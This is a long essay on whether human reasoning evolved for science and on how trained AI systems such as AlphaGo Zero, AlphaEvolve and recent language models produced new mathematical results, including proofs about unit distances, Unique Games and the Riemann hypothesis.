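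The inference from slow progress to a lack of selection for innovation is even weaker. Working out that a wounded antelope has doubled back can feed a hunter but leaves no trace for archaeologists to find. Selection can also act on advantages too small for anyone to notice. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a chapter on human enhancement, gives 9,200 generations as the time a gene variant that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, well within the period Deutsch describes. Selection could therefore have favoured inventiveness throughout that period even if inventive people raised only one more child per thousand than their neighbours.

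### Reasons for other people

In 2011 the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved for argument. By reasoning they meant finding and weighing reasons, as opposed to the quick inferences that people and animals make without noticing. Listeners need to learn from speakers without being misled by their mistakes or exploited by their lies. Arguments help both sides, because a speaker can persuade a wary listener by giving reasons that the listener can check.

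If this is right, people should be biased and undemanding when they produce arguments and much stricter when they judge arguments they disagree with. A speaker can start with a weak argument because an opponent will soon point out what is wrong with it. Mercier recalls that psychologists used to measure reasoning against standards of logic and probability, found that people often fell short, and then disputed whether those standards were right. According to the argumentative theory, people may have fallen short partly because psychologists tested them alone.

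Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested the theory in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) by tricking people into judging their own arguments. They gave 237 Americans five logic problems and asked for an answer and a reason for each. They then showed the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant. For one problem, the argument was really the participant's own, and the researchers pretended that the participant had given a different answer.

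When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53 per cent said they had noticed it. The main analysis covered the 108 people who had not, and 56 per cent of them rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers but 41 per cent of those for right ones, so they weren't simply rejecting every argument they thought was a stranger's. In a second experiment with 174 people, 58 per cent rejected their own argument.

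The share of right answers to the switched problem also rose, from 41 to 62 per cent, but this is less impressive than it sounds because one of the two competing answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50 per cent. People who had answered correctly at first were also more likely to notice the switch, so those who had been wrong were overrepresented in the analysis.

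Participants may have judged the argument more strictly because it seemed to come from a stranger or because it contradicted what they believed they had said, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Trouche and colleagues think that disagreement makes people more careful. If so, a scientist who wants to find the faults in a theory should show it to someone who disagrees with it, since a friendly colleague may be nearly as lenient as its author.

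Groups give people someone to disagree with, and Peter Wason's 1966 selection task shows how much this can help. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break it. Wason admired Popper, and the task is in effect a test of whether people look for refutations.

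In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Nine per cent of the individuals and 75 per cent of the groups solved it. Later experiments found a smaller gap, with 9 per cent of individuals and 50 per cent of groups succeeding in one, and 20 per cent and 63 per cent in another.

A group could succeed by following its best member. But if each student has a 9 per cent chance of solving the task, only about 40 per cent of groups of five or six will include a solver. A success rate of 75 per cent therefore suggests that members worked out together what none of them knew at the start. However, the 9 per cent figure comes from only three of 32 students, so the true rate could be higher. If it was 20 per cent, about 70 per cent of the groups would have included a solver, who only had to convince the rest. Even then, the others had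 to recognise a good argument for an answer they had missed.

These results fit the argumentative theory, but they don't show what reasoning evolved for, because people who make different mistakes can correct one another whatever their minds evolved to do. The asymmetry in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues is better evidence, because a mind that evolved to reason on its own would have needed to be strict with its own arguments.

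### Know-how, invented or inherited

Steven Pinker puts the creation of knowledge much closer to what selection favoured. He borrows the term "cognitive niche" from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals defend themselves with poisons, shells and speed, which take many generations to evolve. People can think of a snare, a poisoned arrow or a way of cooking out a toxin within one lifetime, before their prey can adapt. On this account, our ancestors lived by working out causes. Language and cooperation made this more valuable, because someone who shares a useful idea still has it.

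Tracking is a good example. A hunter who has lost the trail has to guess where the animal was going and why, then look for a print that would show whether the guess is right. This is close to Popper's cycle, and a hunter who guesses wrong misses a meal. Tracking also involves causes the hunter can't see, such as an animal's thirst an hour earlier.

Joseph Henrich gives less credit to the individual. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, he argues that humans are a cultural species, and that genes and culture have driven our evolution together for over a million years. One of his best-known examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it for two days before baking. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but leave enough cyanide to cause harm over many years. Someone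 who tried to improve the recipe by skipping steps with no visible effect would therefore slowly poison their family.

In that case selection favours people who copy without asking why. Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and their colleagues built this idea into a mathematical model called the cultural brain hypothesis, in which large brains are worth having because they store and manage useful knowledge, much of it learned from others. Like Deutsch, they give copying a central role, but the manioc recipe and children's over-imitation count against his claim that nobody can copy a complex skill without understanding it.

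Holekamp and Miikkulainen (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and machines*, object that an explanation of general intelligence should work for every species that has it. Octopuses are a difficult case for any theory based on culture. They solve problems well but mostly live alone, and a young octopus never meets its mother, who dies around the time her eggs hatch. Henrich could reply that he is explaining only what makes humans unusual.

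These accounts are compatible. A band that lived by tracking would also have had recipes to copy and arguments to win, and selection could have favored all three abilities. People's abilities today are also a poor guide to which came first, because thousands of generations of culture have since changed which mental abilities are useful.

### The least intelligent species that could do it

All three accounts imply that human reasoning did not evolve for science, and some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion about human intelligence. In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, Bostrom suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we filled that niche because we got there first, and are not especially well adapted to it.

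The argument depends on culture changing much faster than genes. Suppose intelligence rises slowly over many generations, and technology takes off once intelligence reaches some minimum. Genes then have too little time to keep up. Farming is roughly 450 generations old. Over that time, a genetic variant with a 0.1 per cent advantage that began in 10 per cent of the population would have reached only about 15 per cent. So a species that builds cities should be much the same as it was when it first became able to build them.

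This assumes that a lack of intelligence held people back. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, yet people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. They had not all become cleverer at the same time. A warmer, steadier climate is a more likely cause, so people may have been above the minimum intelligence for a very long time before they began to farm. Deutsch also thinks people had the ability long before they made much use of it.

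Even if Bostrom is right that we are the lowest species above a threshold, that doesn't show how much room there is above us. To judge that, we need to know what limited natural selection and whether a designer would face the same limits.

### More food and wider exits

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask of any proposed improvement to the human body, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody has a good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed since we evolved, what we want differs from what selection favors, or selection could not have produced the improvement.

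The most important change in conditions for the brain is in the supply of food. The brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, or some 400 of 2,000 kilocalories a day. In a newborn it uses 60 per cent. A brain that used a quarter more energy would need another 100 kilocalories a day, which was a serious burden for a hungry forager but today takes about one banana to supply.

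It is less clear how much the extra energy would increase intelligence. The 2008 chapter gives the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability as 0.33, and the 2021 version gives about 0.4, so differences in size would account for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation among people. A larger 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and his colleagues put the correlation at 0.24, which lowers the share to 6 per cent. Increasing brain size alone therefore seems a slow way to improve cognitive ability.

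Birth also limits brain size. A baby's head is about 9.5 centimetres across at full term, and the narrowest part of the mother's pelvis is typically about 10.5. A head 10 per cent wider in every direction would hold a third more brain, but it would barely fit. Caesarean sections have relaxed this limit, and an engineered mind would not have it. The pelvis may not be the main limit, though. Holly Dunsworth and her colleagues argued in 2012 that pregnancy ends when the mother can no longer supply enough energy, whatever the width of her pelvis. Either way, most of the brain's growth happens after birth, so our ancestors could have had larger brains by growing up more slowly, but a long childhood was more dangerous then than it is now.

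The demands on the brain have changed as well. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that small changes to the brain might greatly improve people's ability in formal mathematics, even if they weakened the sense of smell or the ability to navigate by landmarks. Deep concentration is also safer for a mathematician in an office than it was for a forager, who might have missed an approaching leopard.

### Wanting something other than descendants

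People often want something other than more offspring, and contraception is the clearest example. Many would like to switch their fertility on and off at will, but it is unsurprising that humans didn't evolve this ability, since people could use it to have fewer offspring.

The leniency that Trouche and colleagues found may be a similar case. If others would check his argument anyway, an ancestor who spent an hour attacking it before presenting it wasted most of that hour and risked talking himself out of a claim that would have served him well. Someone designing a mind to discover things would instead have it judge its own arguments as severely as a rival's.

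The difference between what selection favors and what a designer wants can't explain why selection hasn't already provided traits that meet both standards, such as good eyesight. Memory and quick learning also helped our ancestors, so a designer who hopes to improve on those traits has to rely on changed conditions or better materials.

### What selection could not build

Materials make the largest numerical difference. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and thin fibres without insulation carry them at about 1. A signal crossing 10 centimetres of brain takes a thousandth of a second in the fast fibres and a tenth of a second in the slow ones. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two million times as fast as signals in the fastest nerve fibres.

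Bostrom and colleagues think that evolution could probably not have produced high-performance silicon chips, however useful they might have been. They add that this kind of explanation fails if selection could have achieved the same benefit another way. Evolution can make nerves faster by thickening them, as in the squid, whose largest fibres are up to a millimetre across. But in a fibre without insulation, speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and sixteen times the cross-section. A brain made of such fibres would soon run out of room. Vertebrates partly solved this problem by insulating their nerves, but no animal's nerve signals travel anywhere near the speed of light.

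Selection can also get stuck, because each small step has to be beneficial. We might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller one is more likely to become inflamed, so selection can't gradually shrink it away. Deutsch made a similar point in a 2023 conversation with the investor Naval Ravikant. Bombardier beetles squirt boiling liquid at their enemies, an ability that could evolve gradually because cold or warm liquid is already of some use. No species has evolved to make a campfire from its genes alone, because half a campfire is useless. A person, however, can plan something that won't work until the last part is in place.

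Some genes help one part of the body while harming another. A variant called APOE ε4 raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common. The benefit comes early, when it can affect how many children a carrier lives to have, and most of the harm comes later. A designer could aim for the benefit without the harm, for instance by silencing the gene in later life.

Finally, selection is slow, and some improvements may still be spreading. Bostrom and colleagues cite two brain-related gene variants that seemed to have spread under strong selection, one within the last 37,000 years and the other within the last 5,800. But later researchers showed that the genetic patterns could have arisen without selection, and a 2007 study found no link between the variants and intelligence.

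All these limits remain after natural selection, but whether engineers could remove them is a separate question. Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about adjustments to a working human body, which they compare to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads. They say that designing the car is much harder. Someone who builds a mind from scratch isn't constrained by the size of the birth canal, but also has to supply everything that already works well in an evolved mind.

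### Not built for it, or bad at it

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so selection did not prepare anyone for reading, yet practised adults read more than 200 words a minute. An ability that evolved for one job can do another well if the two jobs make similar demands. To infer that people are bad at creating knowledge, we would have to show that creating knowledge demands something very different from whatever selection rewarded.

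According to Deutsch, a child working out what an adult is doing faces almost the same demands as an astronomer. Both have to guess an explanation and look for errors in it. If Deutsch is right about the origin of creativity, that origin gives no reason to expect people to be poor at science.

What human reasoning evolved to do might still influence which guesses come first. A mind that evolved to find the purpose behind other people's actions could be too ready to find purposes elsewhere. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen and her colleagues asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted more of these false explanations when they had to answer quickly, so having time to think helped them correct the bias.

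The argumentative theory also fits the success of science, even though, as Mercier and Heintz (2013) note, many people regard social influences on science as a threat to rationality. If people judge opponents' arguments better than their own, a seminar full of rivals is close to ideal for testing theories. Each scientist can be stubborn about a favourite theory as long as someone else is trying to refute it. This works badly where everyone agrees, because then nobody has a reason to look closely.

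None of the improvements described so far would make a mind different in kind from a human one. Suppose faster signals made thinking two million times faster, a generous assumption because thinking involves more than sending signals. The faster mind would do a century's work in about 26 minutes. That would change the world, but a person who worked for a century could still reach the same result. Similarly, a mind that strictly criticized its own ideas would do alone what a department of twenty people does by arguing with one another.

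### If there is a threshold

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* holds that no improvement to the human mind could make it different in kind. On this view, some change in our ancestors, possibly a small one, took them across the only threshold there is, with no intermediate stage.

If that is true, Bostrom's remark is much less humbling. The least intelligent species above the threshold would also be as intelligent, in kind, as anything can be. It would not matter whether selection favored copying, arguing or tracking when our ancestors crossed the threshold, because any route would have led to the same unlimited ability.

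A threshold would leave plenty of room for differences in degree. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he designed in the 1830s and never finished, could have run any program that a modern phone can run, given enough memory and time. But it would have needed minutes to multiply two long numbers, which a phone does almost instantly.

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected to its claim that people don't use their brains' full computing power. The commenter thought it odd that evolution would produce capacity that takes so much energy and then leave it idle, even when lives were at stake. This is a fair objection to the idea of idle capacity, but it doesn't refute a threshold. Copying recipes and winning arguments could have been useful enough to justify the brain's 400 kilocalories a day, and the ability to do astronomy could have come with them without requiring more energy.

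Deutsch's own dates show that much can change after a threshold is crossed. If *Homo erectus* was already creative, brains grew from around 900 cubic centimetres to around 1,350 after our ancestors had crossed it. Deutsch attributes changes of this sort to the demand for more memory, which makes them differences in degree, but also means that selection kept favouring better brains long after the supposed jump.

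If there is no threshold, or there are others above it, a species that had only just become able to build a civilisation might well be unable to understand some things that a better mind could. We can't tell from the archaeological record which is true. On Deutsch's account, a creative people whose customs forbade novelty would have left the same unchanging handaxes as a people who could not have thought of anything better.

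## How trained machines produce new knowledge

Machines provide better evidence than handaxes, which don't show whether their makers lacked ideas or were afraid to use them. The people who build a machine know what they put into it, so we can investigate whether they already had the knowledge it ends up with. That is much harder to do for a crow and its ancestors.

"Trained" describes such a machine better than "designed", the word people often use, because engineers design only part of it. They choose the layout of an artificial neural network, the material it learns from and the measure of success. They don't write the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does, and they usually can't say what a particular weight is for. Similarly, a dog breeder chooses which animals to mate, and may get an excellent sheepdog without knowing anything about the genes or nerves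 that make it good with sheep. The word "trained" also leaves open how much of a machine's knowledge comes from its trainers.

### Following a slope

Gradient descent, the usual method of training, starts with random weights. The computer gives the network an example, measures the error in its answer, and works out for each weight whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce that error. It then changes every weight slightly in the helpful direction:

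new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

A network with a single weight multiplies its input by that weight. If the input is 2, the correct output is 6 and the weight starts at 1, the network outputs 2. If the error is the square of the gap between the two outputs, its slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The next two steps take it to 2.28 and 2.57, and it eventually settles at 3. Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining gap, much as each trial in the Rescorla–Wagner formula removes a fixed fraction of the dog's error. For simple networks, the two rules are the same.

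The slope shows the computer which way to change each weight, so it doesn't have to try several and keep the best. That means the process isn't blind variation in Campbell's sense. Campbell could answer that the slope is calculated only from examples the network has met, and that any improvement on new ones is a gamble. Even so, the process is closer to how Pavlov's dogs learned than to how Thorndike's cats did, and we might expect it only to record what is in the examples.

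Sometimes a trained network finds a method that nobody gave it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and his colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. They had shown it only 30 per cent of the possible sums, but it got the others right too. It had learned to represent each number by angles and to add them by combining sines and cosines. Its examples contained only sums and their answers, and nobody had written the method into the program.

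Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2026 that supervised learning alone cannot make discoveries. Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answers, as in both cases above. The clock network counts against a strict reading of his claim, since it found a method its teachers had not supplied. But they had supplied the correct sums, and a network that learns only this way can't find out that its teachers are wrong, or reliably answer a question that none of them could. To do either, it has to try something and get some sign of whether it worked.

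### What AlphaGo's programmers knew

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games. It then improved by playing against itself. Critical rationalists say that AlphaGo created no knowledge, because its programmers had put the knowledge into it.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, makes this hard to believe. Its programmers gave it the rules and no human games. In each position, the network suggested moves, and a search followed the suggestions 1,600 times to see where they led. If the network gives a move a 5 per cent share of its suggestions, but the move leads to good positions, the search might try it 40 per cent of the time. Training then adjusts the network to suggest that move about 40 per cent of the time, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The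 result of each game also trains the network to estimate who is ahead.

After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It had rediscovered opening sequences that human experts use, and it later dropped some of them in favour of new ones. The programmers couldn't have supplied the new ones, because no human player knew them. They supplied a method of learning and the aim of winning but, as with the walking robot, not what the process found.

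Self-play is much closer to variation and selection than gradient descent is on its own. The program adds random noise to its suggestions so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves. The search and the results of games pick out the good ones, and gradient descent preserves them in the weights. AlphaGo Zero's openings pass the novelty and source tests used for animals.

The knowledge a trained machine produces can have limited reach. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program of the same general type, using a trick that another program had found. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere. An ordinary club player would have noticed, but the program didn't react until the group was lost. It had a great deal of knowledge about which moves win, but apparently no general idea of what makes surrounded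 stones safe.

### Guessing with a checker

In mathematics, a computer can often check an answer that would be very hard for it to find. AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, relies on this. A language model (a network trained on text) writes changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs go back to the language model for further changes. The walking robot's programs evolved in much the same way, but their changes were random, whereas the language model's changes usually make some sense before the evaluator tests them.

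Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the system on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months. The system also did better when the researchers included encouragement such as "You can do this". They don't know why, which suggests that they designed little of its behaviour.

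Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, is a stricter checker. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system by George Tsoukalas and his colleagues in which a language model proposes proofs and Lean accepts or rejects the steps. The system solved nine previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

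| Method | What people specify | What the process finds | Role of variation and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on examples | Layout of the network, examples, right answers | Weights that fit the examples, and sometimes a general method | Very little, since the slope sets the direction |
| Self-play | Rules, search procedure, the aim of winning | Which moves and positions are good | The search tries moves, and results decide which to keep |
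| Search with a checker | The problem and a test for success | A program or proof that passes | A model proposes changes, and the checker rejects failures |

Language models that prove theorems combine these methods. They learn from a huge amount of text and then from practice problems, some of which a computer can mark. Their weights normally stay fixed while they work on a new problem, so gradient descent doesn't produce the proof. The model writes out an attempt, checks it for faults and tries again. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a slow version of this in *The QMA Singularity* (2025). He gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a problem and pointed out what was wrong with its first suggestions. Within half an hour, it proposed a function that solved the problem. He thought its training data might have included something similar, but said he would have called a student clever for suggesting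 the function.

### Points one unit apart

Eight months later, a model succeeded without anyone correcting it. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because almost every point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

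Erdős did better by choosing a different distance on the same grid. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so by Pythagoras's theorem a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting every direction. If we shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, the number of pairs one unit apart rises to about 8*n*.

Those 16 directions come from factorising 65 in the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where i is the square root of −1. Each Gaussian integer corresponds to a point on the grid. 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both points are √65 from the centre. Each extra prime number that splits like this doubles the number of directions but also increases the distance, so the grid has to be larger.

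The best grids give roughly *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs, where *C* is a constant. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the excess over 1 would do the same in every arrangement. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a positive constant. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, *n* to the power 1.014 is only about 1.2 times *n*, so the discovery has little practical use for placing points.

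The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries yield many more unit distances. It used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew both tools but were very surprised to find them useful for points on a flat surface.

OpenAI used a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem in particular. Staff tried it on a collection of Erdős's questions. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that Lijie Chen ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, and the paper has no human authors. A group of outside mathematicians also checked the proof.

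The claim about AlphaGo fails here. The programmers couldn't have put the counterexample into the model, because they didn't have it, and most experts believed that none existed. It wasn't in the training data either. Seven months earlier, an OpenAI executive had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. Those answers fail the test of source, just as the young orca's hunting technique does. The unit distance proof passes it, since nobody had much improved on Erdős's construction in 80 years.

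A critical rationalist could still say that the model merely combined existing ideas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, makes a similar point in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying that the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician" and invented nothing fundamentally new. But most human discoveries also combine existing ideas, and everyone had missed this combination. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests in the same article that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If she is right, much of the model's advantage came from where it searched, and a group of number theorists might have found the same counterexample if they had looked for one.

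### An unfamiliar code

Bubeck's description is harder to apply to the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each of many unknowns can take one of *k* values, and each rule links two unknowns so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy because you can guess the value of one unknown, work out the others from the rules, and try another value if you reach a contradiction.

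This stops working if even one rule in a hundred has to fail, because a bad rule near the start gives wrong values to everything after it. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that even very poor solutions to such puzzles are extremely hard to find. He proposed that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from those in which at most 1 per cent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

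Proofs in this area often depend on a code, which writes a value out at such length that a checker can detect cheating after reading only a few entries. For 100 possible values, the traditional "long code" has one entry for every string of 100 zeros and ones. In a correct table for the value 7, each entry is the seventh digit of its string. A noise test picks a string at random, changes each digit with a probability of 1 per cent, and compares the entries for the old and new strings. In the correct table, the two entries match 99 per cent of the time. In a table that records whether each string has an odd number of ones, they would match only about 57 per cent of the time. The long code's main drawback is its size, which is 2¹⁰⁰ entries in this case.

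In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with its own noise test and a recursive construction. The code differs from both the long code and its shorter successor, and she called it "alien craziness". She still thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist.

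A human team had been working on a related problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a professor at MIT, heard rumours on 11 September that OpenAI had a proof. He and two doctoral students rushed out a 95-page paper three days later. 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) says they had also built a new code and used it to prove a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. The rumours came before the paper, so if they were about the proof OpenAI later released, the model can't have taken its code from Minzer's team.

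Minzer and his students created knowledge when they invented their code, and it's hard to see why the same achievement by a machine should count as something else. People also contributed little to the machine's proof, at least after training. OpenAI said that most of the results it released that day came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of thinking by the most powerful version of ChatGPT.

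The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a wrong plus or minus sign and repaired 14 others, according to 虎嗅网. The Unique Games proof has a Lean certificate, which rules out that kind of error. This pattern of bold guesses, some of them wrong, followed by a severe test should be familiar to followers of Popper.

### Solutions and explanations

The machines' findings may still be knowledge of a lower grade, like the Korean potters' rules. The extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the conjecture with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean.

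*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later, after several independent programs had checked it. It ends by looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that such checks establish the result without explaining it. Written versions of the proof had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge's own description of them as an "unreadable travesty of slop".

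Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had objected to treating solutions as the goal. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve important open problems, but say that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a detailed report in Chinese, sets out the reasoning. Famous problems serve as landmarks because, in the past, anyone who solved one had usually found a new idea on the way. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. A company that counts solved problems to show its model's ability may get the solutions without the ideas.

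Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding changes over time. He mentioned the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The four-colour theorem is an even better example of this. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians felt they still didn't know why. So the gap between solving and explaining is older than AI, although AI has made it much wider.

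The declaration is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't say that machines produce no ideas. We have to judge whether a particular proof explains anything by examining the proof. Reach is a useful test, and the unit distance proof does well on it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, gave "a moderated yes" in a note quoted by OpenAI when considering whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about discrete geometry. It showed that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than anyone suspected. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. They could hardly have done so if the proof had given them no idea of why it worked.

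It is too early to say the same of the Unique Games proof, which almost nobody understood when it appeared, but there are some hopeful signs. Moshkovitz noticed that OpenAI had also proved the conjecture's main consequences without relying on the conjecture itself. When she asked Astra, one of OpenAI's models, what the noise test achieves, it gave her reasonable statements by combining claims scattered throughout the paper. Alpöge's proof likewise covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a whole family of functions. An argument that covers more than the original question has some reach, even if nobody can yet summarise it in a few pages.

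The proofs are also hard to vary, which is Deutsch's other requirement, but only in a weak sense. Lean will usually reject a proof if someone changes a line at random, but it accepts pointless detours, and 17 million lines probably contain a great many. A good explanation of the Riemann hypothesis would leave them out, and people or machines have yet to find one.

### Who chose the problem

Deutsch has a different reason to doubt that solving assigned problems makes a machine a universal explainer. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes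 his view that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". On this view, nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software, because the evidence is the thinker's history of choosing what matters.

The 2026 proofs do not meet that standard. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, Khot posed the other, and OpenAI's staff gave both to a model. The work on the Riemann hypothesis was closer to a partnership, with Alpöge providing months of guidance.

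One small exception is an earlier attempt, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, in which a staff member told Claude to take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question, the share of the zeta function's zeros that can be shown to lie where the hypothesis puts them, raising the proven minimum from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Researchers often move from a problem that is too hard to one within reach, which is why Popper's formula ends with a new problem. Even so, Claude stayed close to the question it had been given.

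Deutsch's standard is reasonable for deciding whether a machine is a person, or whether its knowledge could grow without limit, but it is too strict for deciding whether a machine has created any knowledge. Doctoral students often work on problems their supervisors picked, but we don't credit the supervisors with the students' proofs.

### All at once or by degrees

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* argues that there is no stage between creating no knowledge and being able to create any kind of knowledge. If that is right, machines should gain the ability all at once, when somebody writes the right program, and improving existing methods shouldn't bring it any closer.

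The record looks more like rapid progress in stages. In 2024 Aaronson tried problems like his on the models then available and got much worse results than he later got from GPT-5. AlphaEvolve had made its small improvements by late May 2025, and GPT-5 helped Aaronson with his function that September. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that roughly 50 of Erdős's problems were solved in early 2026, some by people, some by AI and some by a combination of the two, and that several of the solutions were very short. The unit distance proof came in May, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in the summer. Work on the Riemann hypothesis also went through stages, with Claude's partial result in August, an AI proof of a weaker version in October and the full proof in November. Human experts had managed to work through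 the October proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

A steady improvement in skill can produce what looks like a jump in results, so a burst of theorems needn't mean that a model has acquired a new kind of ability. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training a new model on 28 August, and that by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. Small gains in accuracy can have large effects when proofs are long. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete about one such proof in 23,000. At 99.9 per cent it will complete more than a third, and at 99.99 per cent about nine in ten. Real models can go back and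 fix mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

Machine ability is also uneven. As Moshkovitz told Aaronson, the paper that introduced the new code was impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining why that work could be used. Three other papers in the same release failed because of a plus or minus sign error.

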